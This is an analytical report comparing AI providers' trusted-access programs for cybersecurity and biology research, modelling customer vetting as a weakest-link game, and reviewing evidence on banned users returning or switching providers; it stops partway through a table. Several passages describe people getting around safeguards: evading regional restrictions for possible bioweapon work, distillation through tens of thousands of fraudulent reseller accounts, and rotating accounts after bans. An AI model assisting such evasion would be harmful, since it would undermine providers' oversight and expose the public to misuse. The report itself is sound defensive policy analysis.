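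The third applicant is a hospital whose red team tests the hospital's network. It fits both companies' rules best because it is an organization testing its own systems. Anthropic would consider the hospital for Red Team Access if the hospital can document its security program and the team's work. If Anthropic classes it as critical infrastructure, the hospital must also supply its listing in the sector's registry. At OpenAI, the hospital would go through business verification, set up single sign-on and request Red. OpenAI would then judge the team's suitability by criteria that the hospital cannot read in advance.

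Patient data could turn up in the hospital's tests, so Anthropic's retention rule may be a problem unless the hospital has an exemption or can use the planned storage in its own cloud. The hospital may also want to test medical devices. Red Team Access still blocks actions that could cause physical harm, including tests of high-risk safety systems, and Anthropic's published examples for Specialized Access don't include hospitals, so the team might be allowed to attack the billing system but not the infusion pumps.

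If the hospital has no testers of its own and hires Mara, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply for access. The hospital can't apply on her behalf. OpenAI's August terms likewise allowed a customer to give access only to its own personnel.

### Which criteria could become common

A common standard could most easily start with identity. Anthropic and OpenAI already ask individuals for a government ID and organizations for proof that they exist, so making these checks a shared minimum would change little at either company. Both also agree that testers need the owner's permission. Anthropic's rule for in-house teams is precise enough for a shared standard to adopt, since it requires someone with authority over the systems to approve each test in advance. OpenAI already has a similar rule on explicit authorization.

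OpenAI's and Anthropic's account security requirements are similar and becoming more so. After December 15, OpenAI's individual users and all of Anthropic's program customers will need phishing-resistant logins. The equipment they need will still differ, because a passkey that syncs between a phone and a laptop resists phishing but doesn't meet OpenAI's hardware rule. A common minimum standard could require phishing-resistant login for every user and let OpenAI also require a physical key. API keys would need separate wording, because Anthropic restricts how long a key lasts and OpenAI restricts the project or network address it works from.

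OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers are not equivalent. OpenAI's "Red" tier gives customers access to a different set of models, while Anthropic's "Red Team" tier keeps the same models but loosens their safeguards. OpenAI has no published tier for attacks on critical infrastructure, and Anthropic has no separate approval for its strongest cyber model. If one company accepted the other's approval based on the tier's name, it could give a customer more or less access than either intended. A standard would work better if it described permitted tasks, such as writing an exploit for a system whose owner has agreed to the test.

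The providers also have no common standard yet for judging professional evidence. Anthropic's list could serve as a first draft, but OpenAI's published rules don't show whether its reviewers would give the same weight to a CVE credit, or how they judge a firm that has none.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit individual applicants to their lowest tier, but the two tiers offer different access. Jonas gets looser safeguards on Anthropic's newest models but on only some of OpenAI's. In August, OpenAI offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals, but by November it had closed Red to individual applications. Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral may treat people like Jonas differently, and a common minimum standard would have to suit those companies too.

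## How do the trusted-access programs for biology differ?

Jonas can apply for the lowest cyber tier at both companies, but OpenAI's biology programs accept only organizations. Much of the evidence they require is about the organization itself, such as its mission and internal controls.

Suppose Ines runs a virology lab at a US university, where she studies how influenza's surface proteins change to escape antibodies. Daniel works on the same question in Malawi. He has a doctorate and two published papers but no employer. Both ask the general models questions that a weapons developer might also ask, and the models refuse to answer either of them.

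### OpenAI's two routes

An earlier OpenAI program admitted select institutions that already had service agreements. According to OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*, the company considered an institution's intended use and its biosafety and security controls, then let its models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas.

OpenAI now has one trusted-access program for its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its specialized research model. The first, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is open to organizations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organization, as well as a research purpose that fits the organization's mission. Approved uses may include vaccine development, genomics, regulatory work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which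 could cover an investor examining a biotech company. Customers may pursue only the activities in their approved application, and their institution must have authorized those activities.

The organization must also guard against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. It must have channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls such as periodic access reviews, separate duties for privileged roles and, where appropriate, background checks. It must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the program. If the university suspects that a researcher in Ines's lab has misused the program, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. The same deadline applies to unauthorized access and any violation of the terms.

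As in the cyber program, OpenAI can end access without a refund, and the customer must cover third-party claims from misuse of its credentials. Government bodies are exempt from that duty if the law forbids them to accept it, which may matter to a state university. Ines probably can't sign such terms herself, so she would need the university's research office to sign them.

The second route, for GPT-Rosalind, has two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the lower tier, Discovery, as suited to everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited number of organizations. Discovery customers need a further review to move up to the Research tier, where monitoring is less strict.

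Any verified member of an institution who has authority to represent it may apply, but a verified owner or administrator of the institution's OpenAI account must accept the terms and authorize activation. Approval covers internal work by authorized staff but not products for outside customers, and API access needs separate approval.

OpenAI also has a Rosalind Academic Plan for labs at US universities, which includes free seats but no API access. If Ines's university has no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, she can apply as the head of her lab. Her approval wouldn't cover a colleague in another lab, even one with an email address from the same university. A university lab in Malawi can't use the Academic Plan, but it could apply under an Enterprise or Business agreement, since OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide in September.

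Daniel has no organization to apply for him. He could register a one-person company, but the general-model route would then require him to name himself as the person who watches for insider threats.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. When its classifiers flag such a request, the system sends it to the less capable Opus 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that better classifiers cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people with health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Ines would have received an answer, but from the weaker model.

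Anthropic didn't simply make the classifiers more permissive, because biology research is often dual-use. Researchers developing a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic therefore built an access program with the US government. It announced the first enrollments in August in *Expanding support for scientists* and later promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* to open enrollment to more scientists. By late November, they could apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Approval for Mythos therefore changes the safeguards but not the underlying model, whereas OpenAI gives approved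 organizations a separate model, GPT-Rosalind.

Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default. Anthropic temporarily exempts cyber program customers who have zero data retention, but not life scientists, so a drug company with secret compounds may have to give up its usual data terms to use the model.

Anthropic doesn't explain on its Mythos page what a scientist has to prove to get access. It refers to both "vetted organizations" and vetted life scientists, so it is unclear whether Daniel could apply as an individual. But Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explicitly tells independent researchers to apply as individuals.

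Google DeepMind offers tiered access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a version through an API, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model independently. AlphaFold 3 may help Ines with a protein structure, but it isn't a way around a refusal from Gemini, Google's general model.

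### A candidate common scheme

The description of AlphaFold 3's tiers comes from *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published in January by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework proposes tiers that many developers could share, in which the evidence a user needs depends on how dangerous the tool is and whether the user gets the whole model or only an API.

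| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Such users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
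| 4, high | Model of dangerous pathogens' genomes, validated with new laboratory data | Such users with a specific project that needs the tool | Such users with a reason for access |

A developer who offers a model through an API can watch for odd patterns of queries, keep the guardrails in place and cut off a user. Someone who downloads the full model can remove the guardrails and share the model with others, and the developer can't recall the copy. Carter and Butchello therefore ask less of API users than of people who download the model, at every level above the first.

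A user counts as identifiable and legitimate if they have a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or relevant group. If access requires a reason, the user also goes through a stricter identity check, such as a video call or government ID, and shows some standing in science through publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission. If access is for a specific project, the developer might check grant documents, ask who supervises the work or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

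These checks resemble those of companies that make DNA to order. When an ordered sequence resembles that of a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for documents about the institution and a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello don't ask for as much, even at level 4, because a software tool delivers a design rather than physical material.

Ines would qualify at every level. Daniel could use level 1 and 2 tools through an API without any checks. At level 3, membership in a relevant scientific group might substitute for an employer, and at level 4 his papers would help. He would probably fail to qualify only for the full version of a level 4 model, because he has no grant, supervisor or colleague to vouch for the project. NTI's scheme would give him more access than OpenAI's programs do.

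The scheme is based on expert judgment. The project first interviewed people behind six biological tools, databases or other resources who had set up or considered managed access. It then interviewed 15 more experts and discussed a full draft at an online workshop on September 24, 2025. Carter and Butchello did not test how many impostors their checks would stop or how many honest scientists they would turn away. They present the checks as guidance that developers should adapt.

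They also wrote for specialized tools, which are trained on biological data and produce biological predictions or designs. A general model such as Claude is trained mostly on other material and can also explain a method, write code and help plan an experiment. The boundary between the two is becoming less clear, though. In a test that OpenAI ran with Dyno Therapeutics, the best of ten GPT-Rosalind submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what RNA sequences do.

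If frontier providers adopted the table unchanged, their customers would always fall in the API column, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of these models. Even at level 4, Ines would need only a reason for access. OpenAI already requires more, including an approved use and insider-risk controls. The table could still serve as a common minimum, but someone would first have to decide which risk level applies to a general model. The model's breadth alone might place it at a higher level, since Carter and Butchello treat a tool that works across many organisms as riskier.

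### Controls on data

Access rules for a finished model do little if a competent team can train its own from public data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) therefore proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank new pathogen data by how much they could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities.

The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes humans) when they trained it. The model performed poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of the same researchers later trained it further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

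BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Above it, the proposed controls rise as follows:

- BDL-1, such as the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, requires managed access and logs of who used the data.
- BDL-2, such as data on which animals a virus can infect, adds accreditation of the user's identity and hardware keys.
- BDL-3, such as data on how human viruses spread or evade immunity, requires approval of the intended use.
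- BDL-4, on variants that are more dangerous than known natural strains, requires screening in advance.

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave.

The checks follow nearly the same order as NTI's, from managed access to identity to purpose. But BDLs apply to datasets and NTI's levels apply to tools, so one can't substitute for the other. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking could be wrong. They assume that laboratory data on what a virus does are especially useful for building dangerous models, but some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive.

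These rules would apply to Ines as a producer of data as well as a user. Her measurements of how influenza escapes antibodies could fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4, so she would have to classify them before she started collecting and submit her decision to a committee. Daniel could still use existing public sequences, because the proposal covers only new data. A research environment might even save him the cost of computing, but access usually requires approval of both the researcher and their institution, so he might again have nobody to sign for him.

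### The equity objection

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favor people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer organizations, particularly in the Global South. A check for grants, biosafety officers and a well-known name partly measures wealth, so Daniel's difficulty has little to do with his science. Such a check could also exclude the people closest to an outbreak.

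One response is to have a person judge unusual cases. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human reviewer rather than automated checks alone. The same issue came up in March 2026 at a Nairobi workshop on AI tools for pandemic preparedness, which the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a vaccine funder, held with the World Health Organization's Africa office. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* reports that participants wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, under a representative and trusted governing body.

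CEPI also wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance for its planned vaccine-development platform. These two aims can conflict. A reviewer who knows Malawi's research institutes may recognize a good one that has no website, but another reviewer may refuse it. Written criteria make such differences easier to challenge, though they will miss cases that nobody foresaw.

Carter and Butchello also argue that an API can widen access. A scientist who could download a large model may still lack the computers or technical skills to run it, and a hosted tool removes both obstacles. This argument works well for NTI's lower levels, where Daniel needs no approval, but at OpenAI a hosted tool helps him only after someone has admitted him.

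A funder or research network could also vouch for people it already knows. If Daniel worked on a CEPI-supported project, the project could confirm what he does. Bloomfield and colleagues propose fixed deadlines for decisions about data and appeals to a neutral body, because committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to rule on requests for genetic data and their refusals are hard to contest. They also want Congress to fund a research environment that small labs can use, and they would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

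Most of these replies would help a small institute in Malawi more than they would help Daniel. The most useful one for him is probably to have a funder vouch for him, if he can find one.

Some scientists may not want to be identified at all. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of the subjects they study. Others thought international users might hesitate to join a platform run by the US government. Anthropic's work with the US government could raise the same concern.

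### Why biology relies on institutions

A hospital can give Mara permission to attack its server, which largely settles whether her exploit is legitimate. Ines can't get equivalent permission, because nobody owns influenza and the people an altered strain might infect can't all consent. The nearest substitute is an institution that supervises her work and can stop it.

The substitute is weaker because the hospital has strong reasons to refuse a reckless test, while a university benefits from its scientists' research. Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar criticism of US research oversight, which gives much of the responsibility to funders and the institutions' own committees.

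Affiliation also guarantees less supervision than a provider might assume. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the United States oversees laboratory safety and security through a mix of law, guidance and self-governance. The only overarching federal rules with enforceable penalties cover certain listed pathogens and toxins. NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering bind only institutions that take its grants, so a private company without them may run a well-equipped laboratory with no outside committee overseeing it.

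US funding policy nonetheless relies on institutions abroad. Under the *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, federal agencies may fund some risky foreign research only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work. According to *New federal policy prohibits certain gain-of-function research and restricts certain international projects*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, agencies compare the foreign institution with US standards. If an AI provider copied this test, a careful lab with little paperwork could fail it.

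Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such a program might pass a provider's vetting, because the state could supply genuine scientists, publications and an institute with a plausible mission. Providers therefore have to monitor what approved customers do. In September, McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* on five cases in which users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly.

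Cybersecurity programs also consider professional standing, as Anthropic's list of certificates and CVE credits shows. But they can admit Jonas more easily than a biology program can admit a virologist who works alone, because companies with bug bounty programs have already invited strangers to test their products, and the virologist has no such invitation to show.

A single standard could use the same identity checks, business verification and login rules for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's 24-hour deadline for reporting misuse would also suit a cyber program. As evidence of legitimate work, security testers would have to show the owner's permission, while applicants for high-risk biology would have to show a supervised project. Approval in one field should not count in the other, since Mara's certificates don't qualify her to work with viruses and Ines's biosafety committee can't authorize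 an attack on a hospital network. Requiring an institution in both fields would exclude Jonas. Daniel could apply if neither field required one, but the provider would need another way to find out whether anyone supervises his work.

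## Why might one provider's weak checks undo the others' efforts?

Even a standard that suited both Jonas and Daniel would do little to stop Mara if one capable provider ignored it. If nine providers reject her and a tenth gives her a model that writes the exploit, the clinic is hardly safer than if all ten had accepted her.

Economists would call the clinic's protection a weakest-link public good. A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it, as clean air does. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the smallest contribution sometimes decides how much everyone gets, whereas economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the formula X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is the amount everyone enjoys. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational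 public goods*, retell his example of a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in where the dike is lowest, so building the other stretches higher adds no protection.

With a summation good, by contrast, every contribution helps. If OpenAI and Anthropic each paid analysts to track ransomware gangs and published the findings, each extra analyst would help. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If one company found a reliable way to detect forged passports and shared it, another company's weaker method would be redundant.

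These differences affect how tempting it is to free ride, which means benefiting from a good that others provide. The temptation is greatest with best-shot goods, where one person's effort is enough for everyone, and smallest with weakest-link goods, where nobody can make up for another's missing contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. This suggests that providers have less temptation to free ride on each other's customer checks, but a provider that doesn't want to free ride may still limit its own checks if it doubts that the others will do their part.

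### A game with two providers

Suppose providers A and B each choose between strict checks (effort 1) and lax checks (effort 0). Each provider's payoff is

b × min(e_A, e_B) − c × (its own effort)

Here e_A and e_B are the two efforts, c is the cost of strict checks, and b is the value of full protection to the provider. A also benefits from protection against misuse of B's model, because a serious attack could bring distrust and new regulation on the whole industry. Let b = 4 and c = 3.

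If both providers are strict, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If both are lax, each gets 0. If only A is strict, the lower effort is 0, so A gets 0 − 3 = −3 and B gets 0.

Two of these outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither provider can do better by changing only its own choice. When both are strict, a provider that relaxes its checks lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, and when both are lax, a provider that tightens its checks lowers its payoff from 0 to −3. The providers therefore have an assurance problem. Both can get stuck with lax checks, even though neither wants to cheat the other, because each fears being the only strict one.

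If A believes that B will be strict with probability p, strict checks bring A an average of 4p − 3. This is better than the 0 from lax checks only when p is above 75%. With five providers, A gets the benefit only if all four others are strict, so if it treats their choices as independent, it has to be about 93% sure of each one.

Experiments show a similar effect of group size. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, describes a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and the lowest number picked limits what everyone earns. In his version, each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 when another picks 1 loses 30 cents. In earlier studies of such games, the lowest choice in the fifth round was 7 in 86% of pairs, but it was 1 in 80% of groups of six and in every group of 14 to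 16.

Weber then started groups with two players and gradually added others until there were twelve. Several groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7, when the newcomers could see the results of earlier rounds. The lowest choice fell to 1 in every group whose newcomers couldn't see those results, and in every group that began with twelve players.

AI providers might therefore do better to start with a small group. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on a few checks and publish evidence that they apply them, and Google, Meta and xAI could join after seeing that evidence. Weber's players were students who played for cents and couldn't talk to one another. Companies can at least read each other's rules, which should help, but Weber notes that large groups have trouble coordinating even when they can communicate.

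The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's three kinds of goods to computer systems. He found that in the weakest-link case, players reach the best stable outcome if one moves first and the other can see the move. If A openly adopts strict checks, B gets 1 for following and 0 for staying lax, so it follows.

For this to work, B must be able to see what A really does and expect A to keep doing it. A help page is weak evidence of both, because A can rewrite it at any time and outsiders can't tell whether staff follow it. An independent audit or a binding contract would be more convincing.

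### When lax checks win customers

In the game above, B gains nothing by being lax while A is strict. But some of A's customers may leave for B when A asks for their passports. Suppose B gains 2 from these customers. If A is strict, B now gets 2 with lax checks and only 1 with strict ones. If A is lax, B gets 0 with lax checks and −3 with strict ones. Lax checks are therefore better for B whatever A does, and the same is true for A. Both providers end up with 0, although each would get 1 if both were strict.

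This is a race to the bottom with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. B gains by relaxing its checks even if it is certain that A will stay strict, so assurance can't solve the problem. A can't solve it by openly adopting strict checks first either, because B would stay lax and take A's customers.

A smaller gain might not start a race. If B gains less than 1 from A's customers, both providers can remain strict, because B would lose more than it gained by relaxing. But A still has to be surer that B will be strict. If the customers are worth 0.5, for example, A has to be about 86% sure, up from 75%.

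When the gain is larger, someone has to penalize lax checks. With a gain of 2, a penalty slightly above 1 would make it stable again for both providers to be strict. Both could still stay lax, though, because a provider that tightened its checks alone would lose 3. A penalty above 3 would make strict checks the better choice whatever the other provider does. If a regulator caught only half of lax providers, it would have to double these penalties.

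An agreement without penalties may only record what its members already do. Arce and Sandler cite the Helsinki Protocol, in which European countries promised to cut sulfur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. By the time countries adopted it in 1985, most signatories had already made the cut or were well on their way. A pledge to check government IDs before admitting individuals to a cyber program could also just record existing practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic already do this. It might still reassure each company about the other's checks, but a provider that profits from weak checks could decline to sign.

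The members could also exclude such a provider. The economist Arno Riedl and his coauthors let players in a weakest-link experiment choose whom they interacted with. Players who contributed a lot excluded those who contributed little, and the excluded players then learned to contribute more. Groups of every size reached the best outcome, with total benefits 40% to 60% higher than in games without this choice. Strict AI providers could similarly refuse to recognize a lax provider's approvals. But the lax provider could still sell to Mara, so excluding it would protect the clinic only if the provider responded by tightening its checks.

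Courts could impose costs through liability. Varian shows that in a weakest-link case, making one party pay for every failure regardless of fault generally isn't enough. The other party expects full compensation, so it has no reason to take care, and its carelessness alone can cause a failure. He recommends a negligence rule instead, under which a party pays for the other's losses only if it falls short of a standard of due care set by the court. If B relaxed its checks while A stayed strict, B would owe A the 4 that A lost and would end up with −2 instead of 2. Each provider would also know from the standard what to expect of the other.

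In practice, most of the loss would fall on the clinic, which isn't a player in the game. To recover its losses, the clinic would have to sue B and show that B's poor checks contributed to the attack. Because the game omits the clinic, it also omits most of the value of protection. If protection were worth only 2 to each provider, neither would pay 3 for strict checks, however much an attack cost hospitals.

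The providers may also differ in how much they value protection. Varian finds that in the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the whole system is. If strict checks cost 3 and protection is worth 4 to A but only 2 to B, B stays lax and A has no reason to be strict, even if no customers would switch. B might be a new company with little reputation to lose, or one that can't afford staff to review applications. Cheaper checks would help the company that lacks staff. If the cost fell to 1, B would gain 1 when both were strict, and each provider would again need only assurance that the other would be strict.

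### Who counts as the weakest link?

A provider with weak checks undermines the others only if its model is capable enough to help with the attack. If an attacker wants to exploit an old, well-documented flaw, many models may be good enough. If the attack requires chaining together several unpublished flaws, perhaps only a few models can help, and only their providers need to agree on strict checks. The number of providers a standard has to cover therefore depends on the kind of attack it is meant to prevent.

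A provider that rarely asks for ID isn't necessarily a weak link either, because it could protect the clinic by refusing to write exploits for anyone, though that would also turn away honest testers. Effort in the game should therefore be measured by how hard it is for someone like Mara to get dangerous help. Counting the documents she has to submit would miss the safeguards that apply to everyone.

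Releasing an open-weight model has the same effect as supplying it without customer checks, since anyone can download it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*,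 from the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. If an open-weight model can already carry out an attack, attackers can avoid customer checks whatever OpenAI and Anthropic do. Shared checks can restrict access only to capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have, which gives defenders a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar capabilities freely.

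### When strict checks help on their own

A's strict checks provide some protection even if B is lax. After A bans her, Mara has to find B, open an account and perhaps work with a worse model, and some people in her position will give up. The pure weakest-link model is too pessimistic because it assumes that A's checks achieve nothing in this case.

In Varian's analysis, whether an attacker gives up depends on how burdensome effort is for each side relative to what that side would gain from success. If the relative burden is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to keep the attacker away. If it is lower for the attacker, the attacker keeps trying, and the defender has to do everything it can. Having to switch providers may stop a bored teenager who wants to see whether an exploit works, but it is much less likely to stop a gang that expects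 a ransom of several million dollars.

To allow for such partial protection, Hirshleifer suggested ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. Arce and Sandler call these weaker-link goods. The table uses the same values as before, b = 4 and c = 3, with no gain from switching customers. It shows what each provider gets under four ways of combining their efforts:

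| What determines protection | Both strict | Strict provider with a lax rival | Lax provider with a strict rival | Both lax | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lower effort (weakest link) | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | Both strict, or both lax |
| 80% the lower effort, 20% the higher (weaker link) | 1 | −2.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Both strict, or both lax |
| Half of each effort (summation) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | Both lax |
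| The higher effort (best shot) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Exactly one strict |

As A's checks become more useful on their own, A loses less by being the only strict provider, but B also gets more protection from them without strengthening its own. Once the higher effort counts for more than 25%, B does better by relaxing its checks and relying on A's. A provider that advertises how well its checks work may therefore give its rivals a reason to do less.

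The outcome also depends on how much protection each additional check provides. Arce and Sandler give an example in which two players can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, and early units provide most of the benefit. If both contribute 2, each gets a net payoff of 4. But a player who cuts back to 1 gets 4.5, so that outcome isn't stable. In the stable outcome, one player contributes 1 unit and gets 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3. In another of their examples, where additional units remain more valuable, the outcome in which both players contribute 2 is stable.

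Customer checks could resemble either example. If a basic ID check stops most of the people any check would stop, providers have little reason to add business verification and reviews of past work. Those additional checks matter more if serious attackers can easily pass the ID check.

In *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, Cornes and Hartley (2007) modelled shared goods for which small contributions count more than large ones, and varied how much more. In the pure weakest-link case, where only the smallest contribution counts, they found a range of stable outcomes, from no effort at all up to the most that the least willing player would choose. When larger contributions also count somewhat, there is only one stable outcome. As the model gets closer to the pure weakest-link case, that outcome usually doesn't approach the best one in the range. Providers might therefore settle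 on mediocre checks even if they avoid the worst result.

### How strong is the temptation to be lax?

The race to the bottom depends on B gaining more from lax checks than it loses. If a criminal used B's model to attack a hospital, B itself could face lawsuits, lose customers or attract a regulator's attention. If B expects to lose 1.5 this way, its net gain from A's customers falls from 2 to 0.5, and strict checks can be stable again. These losses deter B only if it expects investigators to trace the attack to its model and has enough money or reputation to lose.

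Strict checks can also attract customers. A bank may prefer a supplier that requires strong logins, because they protect the bank's own account. A hospital may worry that a careless provider will have to shut down a product after a scandal. Trusted-access programs give approved testers help that the general models refuse, in return for their documents. With these customers, a provider could gain little from lax checks, or even lose business.

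The temptation is probably strongest at general sign-up. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails gets nothing for showing a passport and can switch to another service in minutes. Some Claude users worried about their data when Anthropic began its ID checks. A provider that required ID from every user might lose many harmless customers to its rivals, so a common rule for general accounts would probably need enforcement.

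Access to offensive cyber tools looks closer to the assurance problem. Most customers are organizations with reason to expect some vetting, and few providers may have models good enough to compete for them. OpenAI and Anthropic might keep similar checks because each can see that the other does. That could change quickly if a third provider offered an equally capable model to anyone with a payment card.

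## Do banned or refused customers move to another provider?

The weakest-link argument assumes that Mara, once banned, will take her work to a laxer company. OpenAI's October 2025 misuse report describes people who used several companies' models, but it has very little on whether a ban made them do so. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the deepfake-detection company Resemble.ai, nonetheless told IT Brew (2025) that the report showed bad actors "hopping between models when they get banned".

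Mara could respond to a ban in several ways, and the remedy depends on which she chooses. If she opens a new account at the company that banned her, that company needs better identity checks. If she was already using two companies' models, she loses access to one, and the other company needs to be told about her. If she joins a new company because the first one refused or banned her, a shared ban list might stop her. If she downloads an open-weight model, no customer check will affect her. Only the move to a new company counts as displacement for the purposes of a common standard.

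### Returning under a new name

The threat reports contain the clearest evidence on people who come back to the same provider. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a covert Russian influence operation that it calls Stop News. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described new ChatGPT accounts producing content for the same fake news outlets. OpenAI concluded that the operators were trying to continue after the earlier bans. They were now making fewer images and more scripts for short videos. OpenAI also found that large scam centers very often try to restart after a disruption.

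Some people prepare for bans by keeping many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and predicts, plausibly, that the person will open more.

The largest known case of account replacement involves companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

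| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

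Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it had in effect already refused these customers. It says they got access through commercial resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning 100 of those accounts would have removed less than 0.5% of the network.

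Anthropic named the three developers with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against one of the three, DeepSeek. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

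The February figures don't show how many of the 24,000 accounts replaced banned ones. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the amount of copying. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, who used just over 3,500 accounts, according to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. That is roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 700 in the February cases. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek again, this time of passing their own customers' conversations through Claude. This could mean that both came back after February, but Anthropic's September report covers activity since December 2025, so some of it may have happened before February.

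These developers had an unusual reason to return, because they specifically wanted Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone who wants help with phishing emails can use almost any model, and so has less reason to keep seeking access to Claude.

### Using several companies' models

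OpenAI wrote in its October report that it was increasingly finding people who appeared to use more than one AI model, but it gave no count. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, repeated the point with new cases. In the cases below, the company could see only the part of the work that passed through its own model:

| Who | What the company saw | What it concluded |
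|---|---|---|
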